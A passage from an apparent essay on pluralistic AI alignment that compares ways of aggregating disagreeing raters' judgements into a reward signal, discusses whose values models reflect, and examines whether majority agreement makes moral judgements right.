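where *F_u* is the expected reward according to group *u*, π_ref is the starting model, and β does the job that τ did earlier. A large group can't outvote a small one under this rule, but a small group can come close to having a veto. If Region 3 rejected every joke on the subject and the reward contained only compliance scores, the AI would learn to refuse such requests everywhere, including in Region 1. If the reward also measured helpfulness, Region 1 might become the worst-off group, and the AI would have to look for a compromise.

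The minimum is also sensitive to noise. If 70% of people in each of 19 countries would accept a reply, and the developer asks 20 people in each, the lowest measured share will typically be about 51%, and the developer will train the model to address a grievance that doesn't exist. Compliance probabilities share a common scale, but Bradley-Terry preference scores have an arbitrary zero point, so the developer has to put the groups' scores on a common scale before working out which group is worst off.

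**A calibrated set of reward models** keeps the disagreement instead of reducing it to one number. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, give each reward model *j* a weight α_j and ask that, for replies *y*₁ and *y*₂ to the same prompt,

$$\sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(y_1) > r_j(y_2)\big] \;\approx\; \text{share of raters who prefer } y_1 \text{ to } y_2$$

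The bracket equals 1 when model *j* gives *y*₁ the higher score, and 0 otherwise. Two reward models would match the joke example exactly if one ranked A, B, C with a weight of 0.6 and the other ranked B, C, A with a weight of 0.4. A single ranking would have to predict that either everyone or no one prefers A to B. The same idea could work for compliance labels, with models that have a total weight of 0.55 labelling the fasting joke acceptable.

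This method protects minority opinions without the developer having to know who the raters are or sort them into groups. Finding a perfect set is computationally intractable in general, but the number of models needed for an average squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε. The researchers also proved that a developer can remove models with extreme views and lose only limited accuracy. In their experiments, the sets matched raters' shares better than any single ranking could. However, many sets fit the same data equally well, so a model in the set needn't match the views of any real community. The developer must also still decide how to act on several conflicting scores.

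Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a way to represent disagreement with only one reward model, which predicts a range of scores for each reply. Developers can then train the policy on a score near the bottom of that range, which penalises replies that some raters would strongly dislike. They tested this on data that mixed two labelling instructions, one to prefer helpful replies and one to prefer harmless ones. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher for 25% of prompts designed to defeat safety training. The best version using low-end scores did so for 13%, but its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. Because the disagreement came from the instructions, the result is only indirect evidence about raters whose values differ. Like the worst-off rule, this method would probably make an AI avoid anything contentious.

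### An experiment with five ways of handling disagreement

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, compared several ways of handling disagreement using ratings from 1,095 people, almost all living in the United States or Germany. Each person rated five AI replies for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, on a five-point scale. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 replies, with about three raters per reply. All the prompts concerned gender. The replies came from a model without safety training, which was sometimes told to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or a believer in patriarchy.

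Raters disagreed in 85.3% of cases, counting any difference, even one between "agree" and "strongly agree". Three people clicking at random would disagree 96% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 within the groups examined, which indicates real but limited agreement even among people who shared a gender, ethnicity or political leaning.

Some groups rated differently on average. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals. Country made no significant difference on any of the five qualities. Germany and the US are culturally fairly close, so this is weak evidence about the rest of the world. But a developer who had recruited by country alone would have missed the differences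 by gender, race and politics.

The team then fine-tuned seven small language models on different groups' ratings using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, scored the outputs. Models tuned on women's ratings scored 0.035 points lower on toxicity than models tuned on men's. Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 points higher on emotional awareness than models tuned on conservatives', and models tuned on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 points higher on the same measure than models tuned on Black participants'.

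Those differences depend on how GPT-4o-mini judges emotional awareness. It agreed with two human experts 85% of the time on 50 replies, but the experts didn't represent the groups. Black and conservative participants had rated the original replies higher, so they may have been content with replies that GPT-4o-mini marked down. The experiment shows that the choice of raters affects a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show which group's model would serve its own raters better.

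How the team handled disagreement had a larger effect than whose ratings it used. These are the changes in toxicity compared with models that had no fine-tuning:

| Training data | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each reply | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority vote did. Some of that gain could come from quantity, since keeping every rating provides about three times as many labels. But averaging did almost as well with only one label per reply, the same number as majority vote, which suggests that quantity isn't the whole explanation. Averaging probably did better than majority vote because a strong objection from one rater still shifts an average but often has no effect on a majority. Keeping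 only unanimous replies did poorly, which is the least surprising result because it discards most of the data.

Ali and colleagues conclude that inclusive methods improve safety, and their results support this for toxicity in replies about gender. But lower toxicity doesn't show that a model represents people's judgements faithfully. A model that declined to discuss gender would have very low toxicity and represent almost nobody. If some raters thought blunt replies were fine, a large reduction in toxicity could mean that their opinions counted for less. To test representation, the team would have needed to ask each group whether the trained models' replies reflected its judgements.

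Converting the five-point ratings to yes-or-no labels shrank the reduction in toxicity from 0.242 to 0.198, so asking raters how clearly a reply broke a rule may be better than asking only whether it did. When the team trained for toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, reduced it by only 0.020. The comparison of ways to handle disagreement used DPO, so their ranking could differ under the reinforcement learning that the proposal calls for.

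### When the AI doesn't have to give one answer

An AI can sometimes leave a disagreement unresolved. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate three ways to do this with the question of whether a city should have more car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want many more, 30% want more with exemptions, and 20% want no change.

- **Overton pluralism** covers the range of views. The AI explains all three positions.
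- **Steerable pluralism** follows a stated perspective. If the user asks it to give priority to people with limited mobility, the AI answers on that basis.
- **Distributional pluralism** matches the population's shares. Over many conversations, the AI gives the three answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time.

A calibrated set of reward models could support any of these. The developer would train a policy on each reward model, then show the user replies from several policies, pick the policy closest to the user's stated view, or choose a policy at random according to the weights.

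All three approaches can work if the user asks whether joking about fasting is disrespectful. They are harder to apply when the user requests the fasting joke itself, because the AI must either provide it or withhold it.

Covering the range of views doesn't settle that choice. The AI could add a note saying that some people find such jokes hurtful, but the joke with the note is a new reply that must be judged separately. Overton pluralism is more useful after replies have been judged, because several may pass. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, most prompts had more than one reply that a majority of raters accepted. A developer could treat compliance as a pass mark and let the AI vary among the replies that pass. Always rewarding the highest-scoring reply would tend to eliminate the others.

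Steerable pluralism suits compliance verdicts best. If the AI sent only replies that most people in the relevant region would accept, it would tell the joke in Region 1, where acceptance is 0.90, and withhold it in Region 3, where acceptance is 0.15. Location is a crude guide to what any one person thinks, so a perspective the user has stated would be a better basis. Even then, the user's perspective shouldn't override rules that protect other people, so someone who sees nothing wrong with threats shouldn't be able to have the AI write one to a neighbour.

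Matching the population's shares is the least suitable way to decide what the AI sends. An AI that told the fasting joke 55% of the time would reproduce the overall split, but in more than half of their conversations, people in Region 3 would get a joke that most of them reject. If 5% of raters thought a threat was acceptable, the AI would make that threat one time in twenty. Predicting the shares accurately is still useful, because the developer can use them to set a threshold.

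Let *p* be the probability that the person receiving a reply would say it followed the rule. Let *b* be the benefit of sending an acceptable reply instead of withholding it, and *c* the harm of sending one that the person would call a breach. Sending is better on average when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which means

$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

If a breach does four times as much harm as an acceptable reply does good, the threshold is 0.8. The AI would then withhold the fasting joke if it used the pooled figure of 0.55 and tell it if it used Region 1's figure of 0.90. For a serious threat, *c* is so large that the threshold is close to 1. Compliance labels don't contain *b* or *c*, so the developer has to estimate them or ask people how they would weigh a needless refusal against an insult.

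## Whose values the combined signal represents

Before the developer compares a compliance figure with a threshold, somebody has to decide how much each group's labels count, and that decision alone can change what the AI does. Suppose the AI tells a joke about a funeral prayer, under the same rule against disrespect for religion. People in Region 1 tease each other about fasting but take funerals seriously, and 90% of the raters there say the joke broke the rule, compared with 20% in Region 2 and 10% in Region 3. Half of the combined population lives in Region 1 and a quarter in each of the other regions, but the developer found only 100 raters in Region 1 and 450 in each of the others.

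| What counts equally | Calculation | Share who see a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Every label | (90 + 90 + 45) / 1,000 | 0.225 |
| Every region | (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.1) / 3 | 0.40 |
| Every inhabitant | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.1 | 0.525 |

If the AI withholds whatever more than half of people call a breach, only weighting by population stops the joke. Let *w* be Region 1's weight, and let the other regions share the rest equally. The breach share is then

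$$0.9w + 0.15(1-w) = 0.15 + 0.75w$$

which passes one half when *w* is above about 0.47. More data can't show which side of 0.47 is right.

Counting every label equally is the hardest option to defend, because the groups that are easiest to recruit then get the most weight. Weighting regions equally treats communities as equals, as the UN General Assembly does with countries, while weighting by population treats individuals as equals. Both principles are respectable, but they lead to opposite judgements here.

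Researchers face the same choice. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared AI models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey. They used weights that correct each national sample but left out those that adjust for population, so that large countries wouldn't drive the results. That makes sense for comparing countries, but measuring how well the models match the average European would require the population weights too.

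### Five candidate populations

The reference population is the group whose judgements the signal is meant to represent. Many projects don't define it clearly. Only 29 of the 70 works that Wu and Bodhwani reviewed met their criteria for classification, which required both a stated aim for handling disagreement and a measured human population to compare the model with.

If the signal represents everyone alive, the developer doesn't have to justify leaving anybody out. But González Barman and colleagues think a panel representative of the world is hardly possible. Even on a perfectly representative panel, India and China would have more than a third of the votes between them, and most of the people judging a joke about a small community's funerals would know nothing about that community.

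Users have a good claim to be consulted because they receive the replies and know from experience what the AI is like. They are also easy to reach, since by January 2024 people in 193 countries could give ChatGPT's replies a thumbs up or down. González Barman and colleagues expect such users to be younger and better educated than the public, and those who give feedback may differ from other users. People who find the AI offensive may also stop using it, which removes their objections from the data and makes the AI appear to have improved.

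People affected by a reply may never have used the AI. If a user asks for a threatening letter to a neighbour, the neighbour has more at stake than the user. Theirs is the strongest moral claim of the five, but the developer rarely knows in advance who they will be. The developer would also have to decide how to weigh a small effect on many people against a large effect on one.

Citizens of the country where an AI is used already settle many questions about acceptable conduct through elections and courts, and they have to live with the results. However, this group excludes residents who aren't citizens, and when the question is whether a joke about a minority is acceptable, the national majority can outvote that minority.

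The remaining candidate is the people who happened to answer. The developer has only their judgements, and representing any other population requires some extrapolation. But recruitment bias can produce a population that nobody would have chosen. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. In a voluntary survey of them, 22% of respondents were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. These percentages are consistent with only 18 or 19 people having answered. Nobody had argued that Filipinos and Bangladeshis should have such a large say in how an AI for the whole world behaves.

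No single choice of whose views count most seems right for every rule. For a rule against threats, the people affected should count most. For a rule about how formally to address the user, users in that place should count most, because nobody else has much reason to care. For the funeral joke, people who say the prayer should count more than people who have never heard it, wherever they live.

González Barman and colleagues also raise the possibility of deliberately over-representing marginalised people. The text a model first learns from already favours mainstream views, so a proportional panel might only partly correct that bias. Whoever recruits the raters would then have to decide how much extra weight is fair.

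Developers also need to define who belongs to a population. For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 150 people from each of four cultures, in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They asked about nationality, ethnicity, residence, language, family background and self-description, and accepted people whose answers together indicated a lasting connection to the culture. Their estimates of a culture's values shifted when they substituted another culture's answers or kept only some subgroups. A developer short of Korean raters therefore can't safely use Japanese raters instead, even though the two countries share a Confucian history.

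### Errors that cancel

Once the developer has chosen a population, an obvious test of a rule-compliance model is whether it predicts that population's overall verdict. A model can pass this test perfectly and still be badly wrong about every group, as in Wu and Bodhwani's example of two equal groups whose approval rates, 0.8 and 0.2, the model swaps. The error in the total is

$$\sum_g w_g\,(q_g - p_g) = 0.5(0.2-0.8) + 0.5(0.8-0.2) = 0$$

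Here *p_g* is the real approval rate in group *g*, *q_g* is the predicted rate and *w_g* is the group's weight. Wu and Bodhwani measure the errors by total variation distance, which for a yes-or-no question is the gap between the two rates. This distance is 0 for the total and 0.6 for each group.

The errors cancel only at these weights. If the first group made up 70% of the population, the real approval rate would be 0.62 and the prediction 0.38. A model that passed its test before launch could therefore fail when the mix of users changed, even if neither the model nor anyone's opinions had changed.

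Less extreme errors can cancel too. Suppose a model predicts that 50% of people in Region 1, 60% in Region 2 and 50% in Region 3 will object to the funeral joke. The population-weighted total is 52.5%, which is correct. But each region's prediction is off by 40 percentage points, and the highest is for Region 2, where most people accept the joke. If the developer used these predictions to adapt replies by region, the AI would withhold the joke in Region 2 and have no clear guidance in Region 1, where nearly everyone objects.

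Checking each group's predictions separately would reveal such errors, but the check becomes noisier as the groups get smaller. The division into smaller groups also has to stop somewhere, and errors within the smallest ones can still cancel out.

### What the developer still decides

Raters don't have full control even when the weights are fair and the predictions are accurate, because the developer still chooses the rules, the prompts and the threshold, and usually keeps a veto.

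The rules given to raters override the raters' own views on anything the rules leave out. InstructGPT's contractors had to flag requests that denigrated a "protected class". OpenAI's list of these classes included veteran status and genetic information, which are familiar from US employment law, but not caste. A contractor who thought an insult about caste was serious would have had to fit it under ancestry. The instructions also gave examples of harm and ranked the goals. OpenAI originally told the contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, but reversed the order for the final evaluations.

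Developers can also leave too much to the raters. In *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024) criticise an Anthropic study for mostly letting crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which they think shows a lack of commitment to defining acceptable behaviour. The criticism is fair, since a vague rule leaves the decision to whichever crowdworkers happen to take part. But their remedy, a stronger ethical framework, would return the decision to whoever writes the framework.

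The prompts limit what raters can object to, but a developer can let raters help choose them, as Yao and colleagues did. Software filtered a large pool of questions, and participants then answered only those they rated at least 4 for importance in their culture, for realism, and for how differently other cultures would judge them. The communities found different situations revealing, including some that a developer working alone could easily have missed. Because the last criterion selects questions on which people expect cultures to differ, the dataset can't show how much cultures differ on ordinary requests.

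The choice of threshold affects how many raters the AI overrules. Under all three weightings, the AI would withhold the funeral joke if the threshold were more than 20% of people calling it a breach, but would tell it if the threshold were 60%, so the choice of weighting would make no difference in either case. A low threshold favours minorities who object, whereas a developer who follows the majority will always overrule them. Some of these minorities are large. In every country covered by the global survey *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026), more than 20% of participants said that generative AI should never represent certain aspects of their culture, such as religious artefacts.

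A veto, like OpenAI's on tailored political content, overrides the raters entirely, but only on the subject it covers. González Barman and colleagues defend some vetoes. They don't want sexist or racist values to shape the instructions given to raters, and suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a limit because many countries have at least formally accepted it. They would have a diverse panel write the instructions within that limit.

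The rules and prompts probably take more power away from raters than vetoes do, because nobody finds out what raters would have said about a subject that no rule or prompt covers. Vetoes attract the most complaints because when a developer vetoes a popular proposal, people can see what they asked for and didn't get.

### Whose views current models match

Researchers usually study whose values a finished model reflects by giving it survey questions and comparing its answers with people's. An influential early test was GlobalOpinionQA, which Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) from Anthropic introduced in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. It contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions, most from the Pew Research Center and the rest from the World Values Survey. For each question they compared the probabilities the model gave to the options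 with the shares of people in a country who chose them. The similarity between model *m* and country *c* is

$$S_{mc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n}\Big(1 - \mathrm{JSD}\big(P_m(q),\,P_c(q)\big)\Big)$$

where JSD, the Jensen-Shannon distance, is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't make its answers closest to those of people who speak those languages. Telling the model to answer as someone from a given country moved its answers towards that country's, but sometimes too far. For example, about 31% of Russians called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable, roughly the same share as in the US. When the model answered as a Russian, it gave that option a probability of 73.9%.

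That model is long out of date, but studies of newer ones still find a Western lean. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that when models answer as a "typical person", their answers fall among those of Catholic European countries on a map of the world's values. One exception is the older GPT-4, which matched Chinese values better than American ones in a study cited in *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026).

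"Western" is also too broad a description. Wightman and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and models from Mistral and DeepSeek, on survey questions about values. The models' answers were closer to those of people who were more educated, better off and less religious. Among countries, the match was closest for Sweden and worst for Bulgaria. Muslims had the worst match of any social group studied. The differences are modest. On a scale from 0 to 1, Sweden and Bulgaria were 0.09 apart, and people who felt most and least comfortable on their income were 0.04 apart.

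The scale favours middle answers, so a high overall score doesn't show that a model shares people's values. Each answer's score is 1 minus a fraction, which is the distance between the model's answer and the respondent's divided by the number of options. On a five-point question, the middle answer can never score below 0.6, while an answer at either end can score as little as 0.2. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score, 0.745, and it often chose the middle. Wightman and colleagues checked whether such habits could explain their main findings about groups and concluded that they couldn't.

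Models also tend to underestimate how much people disagree. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They asked each model for as many verdicts as people had given, then compared the shares that found the behaviour acceptable. The models' shares were close to the commenters' when nearly all the commenters agreed. When the commenters were almost evenly split, the GPT models' shares were off by about 0.34 on average, and even the best models often kept giving one verdict, usually "acceptable".

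Some of that 0.34 is chance. There were about 32 human verdicts per dilemma, and two groups of 32 people tossing coins would differ by about 0.10 on average. The rest is still a large error, since a model that always gave the same verdict on an evenly split dilemma would be off by 0.5. The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Ten values, led by autonomy, made up 81.6% of the values the models mentioned, while the ten values people mentioned most made up 35.2% of theirs. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and the human verdicts came from Reddit commenters, who are not a representative sample of humanity.

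A model may be able to predict what people in a country think without reflecting it in its own answers. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, measured the gap between models' answers and national survey results, with 0 as a perfect match. GPT-5.4's gap was 0.343 when no country was mentioned. Saying that the user came from the country barely changed it, to 0.336, but asking the model to predict how a person there would answer reduced it to 0.270. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved less when asked to predict. This is mildly encouraging for the proposal, since a rule-compliance model also predicts people's answers, but even for GPT-5.4, asking for a prediction closed only about a fifth of the gap. On moral trade-offs, *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) found almost no relationship between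 how models and people ordered countries. The agreement was 0.086, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

Advice is closer to what users ask for. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave three models ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, from users in ten countries. AI judges scored the advice from 1 for putting the group first to 5 for putting the individual first. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local survey answers. The gap was 1.85 for Nigeria and −0.43 for Japan, where the advice was less individualist than the survey answers. The paper suggests that the models hold an outdated stereotype of Japan. A simpler possible explanation is that the models gave everyone the same moderately individualist advice, which would also score above Nigeria's survey answers and below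 Japan's. The average gap is also uncertain because it compares a judge's score for advice with a survey answer on a related subject. For example, advice about arranged marriage is compared with attitudes to divorce.

Because the proposal promises to follow changing values, its signal needs to be accurate over time as well as across regions. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) compared four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with more than two decades of World Values Survey results for 40 countries. Given a country's name, the models generally placed it near its latest surveyed position, though several years behind. They rarely reproduced reversals in a country's direction. If people in Region 2 had become less religious for twenty years and then turned back, an AI standing in for raters there would probably miss the change, whereas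 new human labels could record it.

All of this evidence is indirect, because answering a survey isn't the same as judging whether a reply broke a rule. Yao and colleagues found that people's answers to general values questionnaires only weakly predicted what they prioritized in a concrete situation. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) adds that models' answers to different questions are more tightly linked to each other than people's are. A model can therefore match a country's average on each question without resembling its people.

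These studies also don't show that raters cause the Western lean. The model that Durmus and colleagues tested had learned mostly from English text and North American raters, so either could be responsible. They varied the amount of RLHF and, to their surprise, found no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. This suggests that the pretraining text matters a lot and that changing the raters might achieve less than the proposal's supporters hope. But the evidence is weak, because those raters would probably have pushed the model in the direction it already leaned. A better test would be to train copies of one model on labels from different countries, then ask people in each country to judge all the copies.

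### Local models within worldwide limits

A developer could avoid choosing a single reference population by training a separate model for each community. Feedback from a community's users would continually adjust some of its model's internal settings. Users' devices could calculate these adjustments and send only those to the developer, without names or conversations. Feedback from people everywhere would also adjust every model, but with less influence, to stop any community's AI from coming to support things that almost everyone else condemns.

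The simplest way to combine the two kinds of feedback is a weighted average:

$$\text{signal}_g = (1-\lambda)\,p_g + \lambda\,p_{\text{world}}$$

Here *p_g* is the share of people in community *g* who say a reply followed the rules, *p*_world is the worldwide share, and λ is the weight given to the worldwide share. For the funeral joke, the local shares are 0.10, 0.80 and 0.90, and the worldwide share, weighted by population, is 0.475. With λ = 0.25, the signals are about 0.19, 0.72 and 0.79. At a threshold of one half, the AI would withhold the joke in Region 1 and tell it in the other regions, which is what most people in each region want.

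An average works less well as a limit. Suppose 90% of a hostile community accepts a reply that praises attacks on its neighbours, and 2% of the world does. With λ = 0.25, the signal is 0.68, so the AI gives the reply. λ would have to exceed about 0.45 to prevent this. But with λ = 0.5, a harmless custom that 85% of a community accepts and 10% of the world understands would score 0.475, so the AI would reject that too.

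A separate minimum works better. If a reply needs the approval of at least half of the local community and at least 5% of the world, the praise for attacks fails and the custom passes. The funeral joke is still available in Regions 2 and 3. The developer has to set the 5% threshold and again needs weights to calculate the worldwide share, so it still has to choose a reference population, though this choice matters less. It also has to decide where one community ends and another begins, and how to treat people who belong to several communities or disagree with their own.

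Critics can object that all such tuning commits the AI to particular values, whatever the developer says about neutrality. A developer that uses local models within worldwide limits assumes that communities may differ about manners but not about violence. Someone who believes that one morality applies to everybody will think this allows too much variation. A strong individualist will ask why a person's neighbours should have any say in what an AI tells that person. The AI may also learn to treat unpopular opinions as errors. A user who thinks that eating meat is wrong should be able to reason from that premise without the AI reopening the debate in every reply.

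One response is to train the AI only in how it discusses ethical questions, rewarding it for saying when a claim is controversial and for describing opposing views fairly, and to leave its conclusions alone. This would reduce the pressure to conform, but it still favours open debate over reverence, and many people in Region 1 might find a balanced discussion of funeral jokes as offensive as the joke. Not tuning the AI at all wouldn't avoid the problem either, since it would keep whatever leanings it picked up from its training text. The objection is therefore correct, but it applies to every option. It is a good reason for the developer to publish the reference population, the weights and the limits, so that people in Region 1 can find out why the AI told a joke that nine in ten of them reject.

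## Whether widespread agreement makes an ethical judgement right

Nine in ten people in Region 1 say that the funeral joke is disrespectful. A developer who trains an AI to avoid whatever most people condemn is relying on an argument like this:

1. The rule-compliance model predicts that most people in the reference population judge X to be wrong.
2. The prediction is accurate.
3. Whatever most of these people judge to be wrong is wrong.
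4. The AI should treat as wrong whatever is wrong.
5. So the AI should treat X as wrong.

Researchers can check the first two premises by asking people. The third is a moral claim, which no survey can establish. If 90% of people said that the majority is always right, that would support the third premise only for someone who already accepted it.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, bases the same point on the distinction between facts and values. What people do or believe doesn't settle what they ought to do, because they could be mistaken. He concludes that developers can't make an AI ethical just by having it learn from people's existing choices. Somebody still has to decide whose choices it should learn from, and whether to leave out plainly unethical people.

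Premise 4 is also a moral claim, and it is vague, because "treat as wrong" could mean refusing to help, advising against something, or just not praising it. Evans, Lesage and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* that a median of 77% of adults across 25 countries call extramarital affairs morally unacceptable, the strongest disapproval for any of the nine kinds of behaviour covered. Even if the 77% are right, a woman who asks an AI how to confess an affair to her husband needs help with the conversation, not a refusal.

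Premise 3 is nearly true for some rules. Whether a gesture is rude in a town depends largely on whether people there take it as rude, so a large majority could hardly be wrong about it. Disrespect also depends partly on what people take as disrespectful, but injustice doesn't depend on opinion in this way, since slavery was unjust even in societies that accepted it. A developer therefore has more reason to trust a majority about manners than about justice.

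### Delphi and its critics

Delphi, a model that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, gives moral verdicts on short descriptions of everyday situations. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe training it on 1.7 million judgements from crowdworkers. Delphi labelled "killing a bear" wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. On situations it hadn't seen in training, it matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general-purpose language model.

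These percentages measure agreement with the crowdworkers. If 5% of the labels reflected a prejudice, a model that judged every situation correctly could score at most 95%, while one that reproduced the prejudice could score 100%. Delphi also made mistakes that few people would make. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi found spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children okay, but spending $15 billion wasteful. Visitors to Delphi's website also got it to make racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements, and within days the site carried a disclaimer.

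Talat, Blix and colleagues argue in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) that better predictions wouldn't solve the main problem. They recall a contest, described by Francis Galton in 1907, in which the average guess of an ox's weight came very close to the true figure. Anyone can check an ox's weight, but Talat and colleagues think it is a category error to treat morality the same way. They point out that most people in some parts of Europe hold prejudiced views of Roma. A model that averaged opinion there could learn the prejudice as a moral truth.

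They also object that Delphi claims to describe moral judgements but prescribes them, since it outputs "It's wrong" rather than "most of these crowdworkers would call this wrong". The published version of their critique, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022), adds that such a model can at best mimic the people who supplied the data, at the time they supplied it. People develop their ethics by arguing with accepted views, and they cannot argue with a model of existing verdicts. Talat and colleagues call this "populism without democracy".

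In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues reply that they aim only to describe people's moral judgements. Conclusions about how anyone ought to act would need further arguments, which they don't offer, and they take no side on whether objective moral truths exist. They also changed their stated goal from testing whether language models could "make moral decisions", as Talat and colleagues quote the original, to testing whether the models can "predict moral judgments".

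Jiang and colleagues present their model Delphi as a partial version of a method that the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951, which was to collect many people's judgements of particular cases and look for the principles behind them. Rawls later added that principles of justice must be able to correct the judgements. Jiang and colleagues agree, because crowdworkers can share a prejudice and a model that learns only from them will pick it up.

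The later published version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), makes even more modest claims. It describes Delphi as a system that predicts the judgements of US participants, most of them educated and white, and says that releasing these judgements doesn't necessarily mean endorsing them. It acknowledges pervasive biases and limited cultural awareness, and includes two studies that combine the learned judgements with top-down constraints.

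This reply is adequate for a research tool. A developer who uses predicted judgements as a reward can't give it, because the developer is deciding how the AI ought to behave. The revised Delphi paper mentions other researchers who used the model to align reinforcement-learning agents with social norms in interactive stories. A model can be purely descriptive when its designers release it but no longer be so once someone trains another system on its output.

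Talat and colleagues are less convincing about the alternative. They compare AI systems to seat belts, which protect people without understanding ethics, and they would rather have AI assist human decisions than make moral ones. But a chatbot asked for a joke about fasting has to either tell one or not, usually with no human there to decide. The proposal also partly meets their objection about debate, because new raters can overturn an old verdict, but only by outnumbering the people who disagree with them, since a compliance label contains no reasons.

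### Relativism

A moral relativist can keep premise 3 by qualifying it, so that whatever most people in a community judge to be wrong is wrong *in that community*. On this view, moral correctness resembles legality. Driving on the left is legal in Japan and illegal in France, and neither country has made a mistake. Relativism explains why thoughtful people in different societies still disagree after long argument, and it would justify training a separate model for each community.

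If a community's judgements make things right or wrong there, as relativism holds, then the first people in a slave-owning society to condemn slavery were mistaken, and they became correct only when enough others joined them. This is the usual objection to relativism. Relativism also doesn't guarantee tolerance, because a community that believes it should impose its religion on its neighbours is right to do so by its own standards. Gabriel rejects what he calls a naive form of cultural relativism because it would permit any conception of justice a society held, however oppressive.

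More careful relativists avoid some of this. The philosopher David Wong argues that several moralities can be true, but that many are ruled out because they don't help people live and cooperate. A majority can also be wrong by its own standards. For example, people who prize hospitality may mistreat foreigners without noticing the inconsistency until a critic points it out. So even a relativist has reason to want more from raters than a count of their verdicts.

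### Majorities as evidence

A moral realist thinks that some moral judgements are correct whatever anyone believes. Agreement can't make a judgement right on this view, but it can be evidence, in the way that several witnesses are better evidence than one. The mathematics behind this idea comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that each of *n* people has the same probability *p* of choosing the correct one, and that their chances of being correct are independent. For odd *n*, the probability that the majority is correct is

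$$P(\text{majority correct}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly *k* people are correct, and the sum covers every case in which they form a majority. As the group grows, the total rises towards 1 if *p* is above one half and falls towards 0 if *p* is below one half.

| Raters | Majority correct if *p* = 0.55 | Majority correct if *p* = 0.45 |
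|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

People who are each only slightly better than a coin toss can therefore be very reliable together, but if they are slightly worse, they can be reliably wrong. More raters help only if *p* is above one half on the question at hand. The organisers could check the guesses about the ox by weighing it, but nobody can measure how often raters are right about a moral question without already having the answer.

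The theorem also requires people's judgements to be independent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that secret voting isn't enough to ensure this. Two people who have never met can make the same mistake because they grew up with the same language, teachings and evidence. Such common causes usually push people's errors in the same direction.

Suppose that the members of a community share an upbringing that guides them well on 70% of moral questions and misleads them on the other 30%. When it guides them well, each person is right with probability 0.7. When it misleads them, the figure is 0.2. Each person's overall record is

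$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.55$$

which is the same as before. But the majority of 101 people is now right on almost all of the 70% and wrong on almost all of the 30%, so it is right about 70% of the time, not 84%. A million raters from that community would do no better, because they would all have had the same upbringing.

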